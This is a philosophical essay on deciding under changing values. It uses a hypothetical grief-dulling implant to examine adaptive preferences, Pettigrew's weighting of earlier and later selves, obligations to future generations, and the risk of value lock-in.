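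In *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (2016), Terlazzo proposes looking at the options people had instead of criticising the one they came to prefer. By this standard, approval of a technology is suspect if people never had a practical way to refuse it, even if the technology is good. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) reports that philosophers have not settled what is wrong with adaptive preferences. Dale Dorsey, for example, thinks that adaptation is a distraction and that the real objection is always to something else.

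An adapted preference may also be good for the person who has it. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that after a transformative experience, what someone has adapted to may now suit them better than the alternative would. Even so, a different experience might have been better for their earlier self. If this is right, a society could be right to keep a technology that it should not have adopted.

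Being made to approve is different from adapting, because it can happen even when people have good alternatives. Sunstein mentions the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero loves Big Brother after being tortured. Advertising or a persuasive AI system could produce approval more gently, and some technologies might produce it by acting directly on their users' feelings.

### An implant that dulls grief

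Imagine a brain implant that makes grief milder. When it goes on sale, 70 per cent of a country's people oppose it because they think grief is part of loving someone. Twenty years later, most adults have one and 80 per cent approve.

People who come to approve of an implant that dulls grief may have learned that bereaved parents who have one take better care of their other children and remember the dead just as fondly. They may instead have adapted, because employers stopped giving people time off to mourn and anyone without an implant had to grieve alone. Or the implant may also dull the unease that would have led them to object to it.

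Researchers could separate these explanations more easily if they had asked opponents, before the implant went on sale, what they feared and what would change their minds. Suppose many opponents feared that people would forget the dead. If people with implants still visit graves and tell stories about their grandparents, the fear was mistaken, and opponents could recognise this by their original values. If people do forget the dead but no longer mind, their values have changed, and their approval is weak evidence that the fear was unjustified.

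They could also look at people's reasons. Those who have learned something can often point to evidence that an opponent could check, and they may well approve of some uses and not others, as Australians approved of IVF but not of commercial surrogacy. But people may have learned something even if they cannot give convincing reasons, because it may be impossible to explain to someone who has never had an implant what milder grief is like.

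To test for adaptation, the government could restore mourning leave in randomly chosen districts. If approval fell to 50 per cent there and stayed at 80 per cent elsewhere, about 30 points of the approval would have depended on the lack of a practical alternative. A small fall would be harder to interpret, because people who had never seen anyone mourn for long might not know what to do with the leave.

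Researchers could test whether the implant itself produces the approval by asking volunteers to switch theirs off for several months. If the volunteers then became critical of it, that would suggest that it does. But they might praise it because they miss it, as a smoker misses cigarettes. Researchers could also check whether people with implants had become less critical of unrelated things, such as late trains and bad food. If the implant makes people content with everything, their approval of it is poor evidence in its favour.

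Even if most of the approval came from adaptation or from the implant itself, it might be wrong to take the implants away. People who have had one for twenty years may have no practice at grieving, and the first death after its removal could be terrible for them. Their approval would be a good reason to let them keep their implants, but it would give a neighbouring country little reason to start using them.

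## Giving weight to earlier and later values

A person deciding whether to get the grief-dulling implant faces the same problem as the country, on a smaller scale. They now see grief as part of loving someone but expect to care less about it once they have the implant, so they must decide how much weight to give each outlook. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) compares such a person to a group whose members disagree. The members, which he calls *selves*, are the same person at different times. In a short summary of the idea for Open for Debate, also titled *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he adds that the present self makes decisions for the whole group until the next self takes over.

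His main example is Aneri, who can become either a police officer or a conservation officer. She values conformity a little more than self-direction. The conservation job would suit her fairly well, while police work would frustrate her as she is now. But people tend to take on the values of their workplace, so police work would probably make her more conformist. She would then like it slightly more than she would have liked conservation.

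### Three answers that Pettigrew rejects

One answer is that Aneri's utilities don't really change. Someone who likes lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays should order chocolate for Friday, even if they order on a Monday. They want a pleasant taste all week, and only the flavour that provides it changes. Pettigrew's brother, who hated broccoli, once joked that he had no reason to learn to like it, because he would then end up eating something he hated.

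Pettigrew accepts this answer for ice cream and broccoli, but it is harder to say what Aneri wants throughout. The best candidate is that she always wants to get whatever she endorses at the time. Her score for a career would then depend on how well it satisfied, at each moment, the values she had then. By this measure she should join the police, and people should accept any change of values, however radical, that would leave them slightly better satisfied. Pettigrew thinks this gives too little weight to the values they have now. The measure also gives the wrong result for long projects. His character Chinara badly wants to have written a novel but expects to stop caring about it once it is finished. She will never get what she wants while she wants it, but writing the book would not be irrational.

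Another answer is to let people's preferences about their own preferences decide. Giang values seriousness and sees no point in frivolity, but he would like to be a little more frivolous, like his friend Gail. That seems a good reason to spend more time with her. But these *higher-order* preferences often change along with the ordinary ones. Someone may be glad that they mind losing their grief, then be just as glad after getting the implant that they no longer mind. Pettigrew also sees no reason why the higher-order preference should win, since Giang could end his inner conflict equally well by no longer wishing to be more frivolous.

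Pettigrew may be dismissing this answer too quickly. As Strohmaier (2021) argues in a review also titled *Choosing for Changing Selves*, higher-order utilities deserve more than the three pages they get, especially as they return later in the book. If Giang would want to be more frivolous whether or not he befriended Gail, that wish does seem to favour one set of values over the other. But this answer can't help people whose wishes about themselves would also change.

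The remaining answer is that there is one true utility function, and people's values are their estimates of it. Blandine spent years wanting to play in a band and now wants to study particle physics. On this view, she has changed her mind about how good the two lives are, much as she might change her mind about whether it will rain. Her best estimate today should already take account of what she expects to think later, so she can use that estimate.

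Pettigrew describes Effie, who is 20 and has no strong feelings about joining the army. She thinks it equally likely that army life is worth 9 or 1, and values civilian life at 5. By 30 she expects to be 90 per cent sure of one figure or the other, so she will value army life at either 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 or 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, but she can't tell which. Her present estimate for army life is 5, which is also the average of her two possible later estimates, so it makes no difference which she uses.

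Expecting to hold an opinion later is not always a reason to hold it now. For example, someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes they will be confident that they are floating in outer space. But Pettigrew's main objection is that the answer requires too many facts about value. He accepts that the end of the world is objectively worse than a scratched finger, but the answer also requires a fact about whether physics is better than playing in a band, and exactly how much better.

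### The weighted average

Pettigrew's own proposal is to give each self's utilities a *weight* between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1. For two selves, the formula is

aggregate utility = (earlier self's weight × earlier self's utility) + (later self's weight × later self's utility),

and further selves add further terms. The person then works out expected utilities in the usual way, using these aggregate utilities in place of their present ones.

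The probabilities come from the present self alone. All of a person's selves want their beliefs to be true, so the present self can treat the others' beliefs as evidence and then make its own best estimate. Members of a group could not call it unfair if the person deciding heard everyone's evidence and then relied on their own judgement of the facts, but they could reasonably complain if that person used only their own values, even after hearing everyone else's.

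Suppose the person considering the implant has these utilities:

| | Earlier self | Later self |
|---|---|---|
| Get the implant | 3 | 9 |
| Refuse it | 6 | 6 |

The later self who gives 9 has the implant, and the later self who gives 6 refused it and kept the old values. If *w* is the weight given to the later self, getting the implant scores 3 × (1 − *w*) + 9 × *w* = 3 + 6*w*. Refusing it scores 6 whatever *w* is. The person should therefore get the implant only if *w* is above one half.

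The formula includes some simpler views as special cases. Someone who counts only their present preferences sets *w* at 0 and refuses the implant, while someone who defers entirely to their later self sets *w* at 1 and gets it. *Effective altruism and transformative experience* (Sebo and Paul, 2019) treats as an open question whether rational decisions should rest on present preferences alone.

People rarely know exactly what they will come to value, but they can include several possible later selves in the calculation. If there is a 0.75 chance that the later self will give the implant 9 and a 0.25 chance that it will give it only 1, the expected value is 7. The implant then scores 3 + 4*w*, and *w* has to be above three quarters. This method lets people act on the testimony they have, though it does not satisfy someone who thinks, like Paul, that people cannot even estimate such chances.

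How a person describes the outcomes can affect the result. Suppose Aneri's past self valued calm police work at 8 and dangerous police work at 0, and gave police work 4 because she thought the two equally likely. Aneri now knows that the work is dangerous. If she lists the outcome only as "police work", her past self contributes a utility of 4, which rests on a mistake. If she lists it as "dangerous police work", her past self contributes 0. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail that none of the person's selves would care about any further detail. This removes the mistake, but few people could describe outcomes that fully.

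### Why Pettigrew uses an average

Pettigrew argues that a compromise should be no further from the selves' utilities than necessary. If one self assigns an outcome a utility of 3 and another assigns it 9, a compromise of 11 is needlessly far from both, because 9 is closer to each. To show that this can also happen with several outcomes at once, he imagines three friends who value a trip to the cinema at 3, 8 and 6, and a game of darts at 6, 9 and 3. A compromise of 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts is further from all three friends than 6 for the cinema and 4 for darts.

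He measures how far apart two sets of utilities are by treating them as points on a map and taking the straight-line distance. By a theorem that goes back to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, weighted averages are then the only compromises for which no other compromise is closer to every member of the group.

This is a good argument for averaging once someone has decided to compromise. But it doesn't help them choose the weights, because a person who gives their later self a weight of 0.01 and one who gives it 0.99 are both taking weighted averages.

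### Comparing one self's utilities with another's

Doubling all the utilities of the self who has the implant turns its 9 into 18. The implant then scores 3 × (1 − *w*) + 18 × *w* = 3 + 15*w*, which is more than 6 whenever *w* is above one fifth. Someone who gives their later self a weight of 0.4 should refuse the implant on the original numbers (5.4 against 6) but get it on the new ones (9 against 6), even though the doubling has not changed what the later self wants, or how much it wants one thing compared with another.

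The reason is that the scale on which people measure utilities is arbitrary. Suppose a person calls their worst outcome 0 and their best outcome 10. If they would be equally happy with a third outcome for certain or with a 0.6 chance of the best and a 0.4 chance of the worst, the third outcome has a utility of 6. If they had called the best outcome 20 instead, the third would have a utility of 12. Pettigrew compares combining utilities from different scales to averaging the Earth's temperature using Celsius for the northern hemisphere and Fahrenheit for the southern, which nobody would do. R. A. Briggs pointed out in 2015 that the same difficulty arises between one person's earlier and later selves.

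The zero point of the scale matters too. Adding 4 to all the utilities of the self with the implant turns its 9 into 13, and *w* then only has to be above 0.3. This later self exists only if the person gets the implant, so raising its utilities helps only that option. In many group decisions, the same people judge every option, so such an addition would raise every option equally and leave the choice unchanged.

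Economists and philosophers have proposed several ways to measure different people's values on one scale, and Pettigrew finds that none of them works for one person's earlier and later selves. One rule gives everyone's worst outcome 0 and their best outcome 1. Pettigrew imagines Michael, who keeps thinking of more horrible tortures. Each new torture becomes his worst outcome and raises the scores of the outcomes between it and the best, so by this rule he would value a lemon ice cream more merely because he had thought of something worse.

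The economist John Harsanyi suggested imagining oneself in other people's places and ranking the results. For instance, a person would have to judge whether it is worse to be their present self without a job or their future self with a child who has lost one. Paul's main claim is that people can't do this before a transformative experience.

Aneri presumably likes chocolate ice cream as much after joining the police as before, but that doesn't give her an outcome whose value has stayed the same. Pettigrew's outcomes include everything a person cares about, so the outcome is eating ice cream and being a police officer, and Aneri has changed her mind about being a police officer. At most, she can say that chocolate ice cream still adds as much value as it used to, which fixes the size of the units on her scale but not the zero point.

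Pettigrew therefore asks people to compare the size of a change in their values with a difference they already understand, a method he calls *matching intervals*. Suppose the earlier self gives 3 to life with the implant and 9 to life without it in a house by the sea, a gap of 6. If the later self judges that its value for life with the implant has risen by the same amount, then its utility for that life is 3 + 6 = 9 on the earlier self's scale, not 18. A second comparison of this kind, about a different outcome, fixes the rest of the scale.

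This seems the most promising of the proposals, because people do make such comparisons. A new parent might say that the value they place on family has risen by more than the difference in value between their dream job and their current one. But only the later self can make the comparison, and the person has to decide before that self exists. They can ask people who already have the implant, but those people may not remember accurately how strongly they used to want things. If their answers placed the true figure between 7 and 12, for example, the threshold that *w* must exceed would lie somewhere between one third and three quarters. This would settle the matter only for people who strongly favour one of their selves.

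### How much each self should count

Pettigrew holds that rationality places very few constraints on the weights, but that some are more reasonable than others. He gives more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one, an idea he takes from Derek Parfit. Two selves are close if they share many memories and values. This usually favours next year's self over the self of thirty years from now, though an abrupt change could make even next year's self distant. Giving close selves more weight also keeps people from abandoning their values whenever other values would be easier to satisfy.

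The values of past selves deserve weight if the present self is justly benefiting from sacrifices those selves made. If Blandine can afford university only because she went without holidays for years to save up for a tour with her band, she may owe something to the musician she used to be. In Open for Debate, Pettigrew describes such debts as something like moral duties. The values of future selves also deserve some weight, because those selves have to live with the decision.

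Even equal weights favor the values a person expects to hold for longer. If each year of a person's life counts as one self, a forty-year-old who expects forty more years with the implant would give those later years a combined weight of 40/41, or about 0.98, leaving about 0.02 for the present self. To weight present and later values equally overall, this person must give the present year forty times as much weight as each later year.

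How long a change lasts also seems to matter. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) describes someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media at one o'clock, wants to stay for half an hour once logged on, and afterwards wishes they had left after five minutes. He notes that people side with the earlier preference more readily here than in cases such as parenthood, perhaps because the change is so brief. Averaging earlier and later values can reflect this because the selves before and after the visit agree. It doesn't help in the same way with the implant, because the old values may never return.

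Closeness also changes over time. At forty, someone might pay a lawyer to commit their savings to one purpose, and at sixty-five pay another to undo the commitment, because at each age they gave the most weight to the values they held then. Pettigrew argues that people are not irrational just because they can lose money this way.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, doubts that all this gives much practical guidance. The review discusses Pettigrew's case of Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities after he retires. He likes the idea, but he can't reverse the decision, and he knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks that Fernando should sign up, because he is closer to his present self than to his retired one.

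Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable for her to give her retired self more weight, since that self's values are morally better. The formula allows her to do this or the opposite. Burri concludes that the formula is mainly useful for checking decisions that people have reached in some other way, but also doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

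Considering which values are morally better works well for Fernanda because hardly anyone thinks that pet portraits matter more than charity. It is less useful to the person considering the implant. Their earlier self thinks that minding less about a death is a moral loss, and their later self may think that it is a relief and no moral loss at all, so any judgement about whose values are better would take one side of the disagreement. The formula still implies that, on the original numbers, they should get the implant only if their later self deserves more than half the weight. If they think that their present values should count for at least as much as their later ones, it implies that they should not get it.

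### Whether a future self is somebody else

Paul's objection that the average treats a person's future selves as other people is most damaging to the argument from fairness. A member of a group can complain if the person in charge ignores their values. But if the later self is the same person, it is less clear that ignoring their later values wrongs anyone, and doing so looks more like imprudence than injustice. Someone thinking about parenthood also wants to know whether to become a parent, which seems a different question from how to treat a parent fairly.

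Pettigrew answers that the idea of a divided self has a long history. On some interpretations, the Buddhist doctrine of *anattā* denies that anyone is a single, unchanging individual throughout life, and David Hume made a similar claim. More recently, feminist philosophers such as Jean Grimshaw and Seyla Benhabib argued that people typically lack the unified self that many accounts of autonomy assume. This history makes the idea respectable but gives little reason to use it when deciding whether to have a child.

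A better reply may be that the formula works without the idea. Someone who thinks they are one person from birth to death still has different utilities at different times and has to combine them. They can take *w* to measure how much they care about satisfying the values they will have later. But they can no longer claim that they owe their later self a fair share, so they have less reason to object to someone who sets *w* at 0.

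Another dispute is about which opinions to count. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who would prefer to be single if they married and would prefer to be married if they stayed single. He argues that when people decide what to do for their own good, they should ignore how they would feel about a life if they did not lead it. Suppose this person would rate marriage 5 and single life 7 if they married, but single life 3 and marriage 8 if they stayed single. They would regret either choice. If Bykvist is right, they should ignore the 7 and the 8, which are ratings of the life they would not be leading. That leaves 5 for marriage and 3 for single life, which favours marrying if both figures are on the same scale.

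Pettigrew's formula is consistent with this lesson. It includes what the self with the implant thinks of having it, but not what that self thinks of refusing it. It also includes the earlier self's opinion of the implant. Someone might want to exclude that opinion too, since the earlier self has never had an implant. They would then compare 9 with 6 and choose the implant, but they would also have to accept almost any change that left them more satisfied. It seems better to keep the earlier opinion, because the earlier self is not an outsider but the first part of whichever life the person goes on to lead.

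### When the choice changes the weights

Pettigrew allows the weights to differ between outcomes, though he keeps them the same in Aneri's case. If the weights depend on closeness, they will often differ, because an option that changes someone's values makes their later self more distant. The person might give their later self a weight of 0.5 if they refuse the implant but only 0.2 if they get it. On the original numbers, the implant would then score 3 + 6 × 0.2 = 4.2, well below 6.

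That may seem a sensible way to protect present values, but it can lead to strange results. Imagine a different technology, and a person whose later years will be hard whatever they do:

| | Earlier self | Later self | Weight of later self | Aggregate utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 7 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.2 |
| Refuse | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 |

Refusing is better by one point at both times, yet adopting scores higher, only because it would change the person so much that their later unhappiness counts for less. If the later years will be good, the bias favors refusing. If adopting has utilities of 5 and then 9, and refusing has 4 and then 8, the same weights give adopting a score of 5.8 and refusing a score of 6, although adopting is better at both times.

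A person can avoid both results by giving their later self the same weight whichever option they choose. In the table, refusing would then score one point higher at any weight. But closeness can no longer determine the weight, since it gives 0.2 for one later self and 0.5 for the other. For the grief implant, a shared weight of 0.2 favors refusing, while 0.5 produces a tie. Even so, a shared weight seems better. A person has some reason to resist becoming somebody very different, but that is not a good reason to care less about how their life will go if they change.

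## The values of present and future generations

A country that decides whether to allow the grief-dulling implant is deciding largely for other people. Sixty years later, most of its adults will have been unborn or very young when it decided. If the country allowed the implant, they will have grown up among adults who barely mourn.

People are entitled to take some risks with their own future that they are not entitled to take with somebody else's. If Aneri joins the police and comes to hate the job, she has been unlucky or imprudent, but a generation that adopts a technology its grandchildren come to hate may have wronged them.

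The usual way to make such a risk acceptable is to ask for the consent of the people who will bear it, which is impossible when they have not been born. Nor can a government decide by working out what they would agree to, because that probably depends on what the government chooses. People who grow up with the implant would presumably accept it, while people who grow up without it would presumably refuse it.

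### Different choices, different people

The choice may also determine who is born. In Pettigrew's version of what Derek Parfit called the *non-identity problem*, a child Deborah conceives now would get cancer, but she could have a healthy child by waiting three months. That would be a different child, from a different egg and sperm. The child she would have now can't complain that waiting would have spared them the cancer, because they would never have existed if she had waited. Unless their life is not worth living, she has not made them worse off. Most people still think she should wait.

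A widely used technology can have the same effect on a whole population. The pill changed when people had children, and cars and telephones changed whom they met. Moving a conception by a month produces a different child, who will grow up to have children with somebody different. After a few generations, there may be hardly anyone alive who would have existed without the technology. Suppose a country adopts the implant, and three generations later its people are lonelier than a population that still grieved would have been. They can't say that the implant made them lonelier, because without it other people would have been born instead.

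Parfit suggested that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. This principle explains why Deborah should wait, because nearly everyone agrees that an aggressive cancer at forty makes a life go worse. The principle is less helpful with the implant, since people who grow up with it may disagree with people who grow up without it about whether a life with little grief is better.

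The non-identity problem doesn't excuse everything the present generation does. A child who is five when the country decides whether to adopt the technology will exist either way, and can later complain that the decision left them worse off. But people born much later may owe their existence to the technology, which gives them a reason to be glad of it that has nothing to do with its merits.

### Ten generations against one

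Suppose the present generation values adopting a technology at 3 and refusing it at 6. Ten later generations of the same size would each value adoption at 9 if it had happened, and refusal at 6 if it had not. If every generation has equal weight, the averages are

adoption: (3 + 10 × 9) ÷ 11 ≈ 8.5

refusal: (6 + 10 × 6) ÷ 11 = 6.

The present generation's objection hardly affects the result. If that generation valued adoption at −20 instead of 3, adoption would still score higher, at about 6.4 to 6. By the same calculation, almost anything would be worth adopting if it made the people living with it content enough, including a drug that left everyone delighted with whatever they had, or a dictatorship that trained children to love it.

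The result would reverse only if the present generation counted for more than half of the total. Each of its members would then need more than ten times the weight of a later person, or more than a hundred times with a hundred later generations. If weight instead declined with each generation, refusal would come out ahead in this example only if each generation counted for about half as much as the one before it, or less. A grandchild would then count for a quarter as much as someone alive now, and it is hard to see why a grandchild's broken leg should matter only a quarter as much as anybody else's.

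The comparison is harder still if the technology changes how many people there are. Suppose adoption would double the size of each later generation, but each person in it would value their life at only 5. Adoption would then have a higher total than refusal (3 + 20 × 5 = 103, against 66) but a lower average (about 4.9, against 6). Choosing between them would require deciding whether a larger population makes up for less satisfying lives.

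Ignoring later generations would also be strange, since most of the lives affected will be theirs. The sum seems wrong because it counts their contentment regardless of how it came about. There are at least four other ways to decide: act on present values, defer to later values, judge the process by which values change, or leave the choice to later generations.

### Acting on present values

Blackford, who favors deciding by present values, doubts that a cosmic purpose could bind people who don't care about it. One could likewise doubt that the values of people born two hundred years from now could bind people today who don't care about them.

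On this view, ten later generations don't outweigh the present one just because they are more numerous. They matter to the extent that the present generation cares about them, which may be a great deal. Many people want their grandchildren to live well by the grandchildren's own standards, and that wish is itself a present value. But the view gives a generation that cared nothing for its successors no reason to consider their interests. Such a generation could still have had a duty to them even if, as a defender might reply, no argument would have moved it.

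Agar's appeal to human values begins with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace human beings with "pod people", who feel no emotion and want above all to convert everyone else. Davies (2016) explains in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* that Agar does not think it objectively bad to be a pod person. Pod people are satisfied, and glad to be rid of their troubling emotions. But Agar thinks it would be a mistake for a human being to become one, because some experiences have value for members of one species but not another.

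Agar therefore judges an enhancement by more than how much it increases an ability. The chess computer Deep Blue had 700,000 games in its memory and could evaluate 200 million positions per second. A player whose brain chip gave them the same powers would win more prizes but might lose what Garry Kasparov got from developing his talent over many years. In Agar's view, this loss counts against the chip even if the player would never feel it.

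Davies thinks the argument is better without the appeal to species. A young radical may worry that she will grow up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. Ruthless capitalism is human, but she still has a reason to resist the change, because her present values matter so much to her. Davies compares her reason with what the philosopher G. A. Cohen called a conservative bias, a reason to keep a valuable thing even when something better could replace it. Someone with this bias would not destroy a beautiful statue to make a slightly finer one, and most people would not drop an old friend for a more amusing one. Cohen did not think this bias should always outweigh other considerations.

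A country could have this sort of reason to keep its mourning customs even if its citizens' grandchildren would be happier without them. But the grandchildren would have the same sort of reason to keep any friendships and customs that had developed around the implant.

A more serious objection comes from a review of Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* came out in 1956, when many Americans thought that Communists had been brainwashed. The reviewer imagines Romans thinking much the same about early Christians, and Southern segregationists about civil rights campaigners. Each group saw a threat to its fundamental values, and Agar may be in a similar position.

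Someone who favours present values could answer that segregationists also believed in fairness or Christian love, which gave them reason to reject segregation. That was true of many of them, but some societies with terrible values may not also hold better ones that would correct them.

### Deferring to later values

People who would defer to later values can also cite segregation. If earlier generations were often wrong where their descendants disagreed with them, the present generation is probably wrong about some things too, and its descendants may be able to say which.

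But there is no single group of descendants to defer to. Suppose someone in 1800 had wanted to judge the abolition of slavery by the values of 2000. People who grew up long after abolition would have approved of it, but people in a world where slavery had lasted another two centuries might well not have. Likewise, the later generations that value adoption at 9 exist only if adoption happens, so deferring to them means assuming that the technology will be adopted.

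How values improved in the past matters too. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's view that the most important ways to improve moral beliefs are reason, reflection, empathy, and persuasion based on them. A society does not become morally better just because it grows faster or has more children than its rivals. If MacAskill is right, people should expect moral progress from a technology only if it helps them reason or understand one another, or at least leaves those abilities intact. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values. If he is right, past improvements had some other cause, which might not operate again.

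### Lewis on power over successors

The writer C. S. Lewis thought that a generation able to choose its successors' values would be exercising power over them, even if the successors were content. *The Abolition of Man* (1943) argues that humanity's power over nature is always the power of some people over others. For example, an airline can refuse to carry a passenger, and a government can use the radio for propaganda. Earlier generations have this kind of power over later ones because they shape the world later people grow up in.

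Parents and teachers have never been able to produce exactly the children they wanted, and each generation has rebelled against the one before. Lewis imagines an age that learns to make its descendants whatever it pleases. Those descendants would be weaker, even with wonderful machines, because their ancestors would already have decided how they would use the machines. A small minority, whom Lewis calls the Conditioners, would make this decision for all of their descendants.

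Lewis had no objection to moral education. He believed in an objective morality common to the great traditions, which he called the *Tao*. Teachers who pass it on are bound by it themselves, and he compared them to grown birds teaching young ones to fly. The Conditioners are more like poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. They treat conscience as something to manufacture, so they can't use it to decide which kind to make. Lewis expected them to act on their own impulses instead.

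In a 2024 essay on the book, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that Lewis confuses changing people's values with changing which people exist. Suppose someone can create either Alice, who would care only about making paperclips, or Bob, who would love joy and beauty and be glad to be alive. Creating Bob overrides no one's existing values, whereas breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain while she sleeps would change her values against her will. Influence on distant generations is nearly always more like creating Bob, because our actions also affect which people are born (the non-identity problem).

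Bob also seems free. Suppose his creator gives him a machine that can make either joy or paperclips, knowing that he will choose joy. Bob can think about it for as long as he likes, nobody is threatening him, and he chooses joy because he loves it. Carlsmith concludes that one person's freedom to create Bob does not reduce Bob's own freedom. The Conditioners also don't have to rely on impulse. If they wonder whether to make people love cruelty, they can reject the idea because they already care about happiness, and they need no standard beyond their existing values.

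These replies weaken Lewis's claim that the successors would be slaves, but they do not remove his worry about power. Carlsmith accepts that a dictator who filled the future with happy, loyal copies of himself would be a tyrant, even though every copy would be glad to exist. This seems wrong because one person decided what everyone would be like. The distinction between Alice and Bob is also less helpful for children who are already alive. A young child, as Carlsmith puts it, is "somewhere in between a lump of clay and a fully-formed agent", so parents cannot simply ask what the child values, and they cannot avoid shaping the child.

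Refusing to influence successors does not avoid the problem either, because accident and other people would then shape the successors' values. Carlsmith sees no reason to think that either has a better claim to do so than the present generation.

### Judging the process

If people can't avoid shaping their successors, they can still ask how they do it. Carlsmith thinks it matters whether people agreed to an influence on their values, understood it and were free to decline it. The method matters too, since many people would be happy for someone to try to change their moral views with a thought experiment, but not by altering their brain. A technology that led people to new values through experience and argument would meet these standards more easily than one that directly removed their unease.

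The test has exceptions. Carlsmith imagines a Nazi about to shoot five children. A bystander can stop the Nazi only with a dart that will permanently make him kind, and Carlsmith thinks the bystander may use it. The test also applies mainly to adults, because infants can't agree to their upbringing. Even a good process doesn't guarantee good values, because a free and well-informed debate could still leave a society crueller.

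Economists face a version of the problem because they usually measure welfare by people's preferences. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) asks how anyone can evaluate an economic system "with a measuring rod that itself changes with the system". Economists have known about this difficulty since at least Harsanyi's *Welfare economics of variable tastes* (1953), but Mattauch and Hepburn (2016) report that economists have rarely explored what it means for welfare.

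One approach is to correct preferences before counting them. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, distinguishes people's actual preferences from their *informed* ones, roughly those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. This would correct the preferences of opponents who wrongly believe the implant makes people forget the dead. But two generations could know the same facts and still disagree about whether grief is part of love.

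Von Weizsäcker's approach is to ask whether people could get from one way of life to another through a series of changes, each of which they prefer at the time. He calls such a series an *improvement path*. Suppose the implant comes in a mild and a strong form, and people's values depend on what they are used to:

| People used to | Value of no implant | Value of mild implant | Value of strong implant |
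|---|---|---|---|
| No implant | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Mild implant | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Strong implant | 4 | 6 | 9 |

Only comparisons within a row matter. People with no implant prefer having none to having the strong form, while people with the strong form prefer to keep it. Von Weizsäcker thinks there is no good way to settle such a disagreement directly. But people with no implant would willingly take the mild form, and once they were used to it, they would willingly take the strong one. No series of improvements leads from the strong implant back to none, so by this standard the strong implant is better.

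The standard would be useless if a series of improvements could end where it began. Someone who always wants the life they don't have might move from the city to the country and back again, feeling better off each time and getting nowhere. Von Weizsäcker proves that this can't happen if preferences are adaptive, by which he means that people value their actual situation more highly, compared with the alternatives, than they would if they were used to something else. Under some technical conditions, every situation *x* then has a number *V*(*x*), and

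*V*(*y*) > *V*(*x*) exactly when an improvement path leads from *x* to *y*.

The later *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2013) concludes that welfare economics is possible with changing preferences if and only if they are adaptive. It is surprising that adaptation makes welfare comparisons consistent, since it usually seems like a reason to distrust people's preferences.

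But consistency is not enough to show that a change was good. As with Blackford's small steps, people may accept the second change only because of what the first did to them. The mild implant, for instance, might dull the unease that would have made them refuse the strong one. An improvement path is therefore more persuasive when the people taking each step could still have seen if something was wrong with it.

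### Leaving the choice to successors

A generation could also try to leave the choice open for its successors, who will know more about the technology and will have to live with it. Von Weizsäcker makes a related point about income. If someone's income rises and prices stay the same, they can still buy everything they used to buy, so they are better off however their tastes change. A country might similarly try to pass on both the implant and a way of life in which people have the time and company to mourn.

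Keeping the choice open for future generations is often impossible once a technology is adopted, because widespread use can destroy the alternative, as when a signing school closes because too many families choose cochlear implants. Waiting can also harm people alive now. If a treatment to slow ageing arrives fifty years late, many people who wanted it will have died. Nor is waiting neutral, because the next generation will judge the technology by values they formed growing up without it. They will also be deciding for their own successors, and if every generation passes the choice on, the technology will never be adopted.

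The case for leaving the choice open is much stronger when the alternative is *value lock-in*, where a set of values becomes very hard to change. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical discussion of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, quotes the book's comparison of society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but which may later set. The critic considers it contentious both that society is so easy to shape now and that it will become rigid later.

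In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill gives reasons to expect this. In the past, even the most powerful people died, and they could not control what the next generation would believe. Technology could remove both limits. Rulers might live indefinitely, or design successors who share their values. Such a regime would not need secret police, because its citizens would have been made to endorse it. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence could make it feasible to preserve a set of values, and to run institutions that pursue them, for millions of years.

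Even without a dictator, parents who could choose their children's values might choose their own. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, designing children's values could end it. Hardly anyone would notice, because each generation would think its parents had been right.

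If a locked-in society contains a thousand contented generations, the equal-weight sum counts every one of them in favour of the decision that produced them. Those generations have no realistic chance of finding out that they are wrong, but the sum cannot count this as a loss.

According to *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill thinks that if lock-in is going to happen anyway, locking in open-minded values is better than locking in narrow ones, but removing the risk altogether would be better still. If everyone knew that nobody could lock in their values, they would also have less reason to race to do it first.

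Keeping the future open may require some permanent rules, a problem MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox. For example, he favours protecting free speech and preventing any one country from becoming dominant, partly so that humanity could reflect for a long time before doing anything irreversible. Hanson objects that an authority strong enough to enforce such rules could itself freeze values. He is also less worried about lock-in through immortality, since firms, cities and nations can last for centuries and still change their values a great deal. Both points seem reasonable, but the comparison with cities is limited because no city has ever been able to choose what its future citizens will want.

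### Whether there are moral truths to discover

How far people should trust the values of later generations depends partly on whether there are moral truths, meaning facts about right and wrong that do not depend on what anybody thinks. If there are, later generations could know more about them, as later astronomers know more about the stars. Deferring to a better-informed generation would then make sense in principle, even if its conclusions seemed repugnant now.

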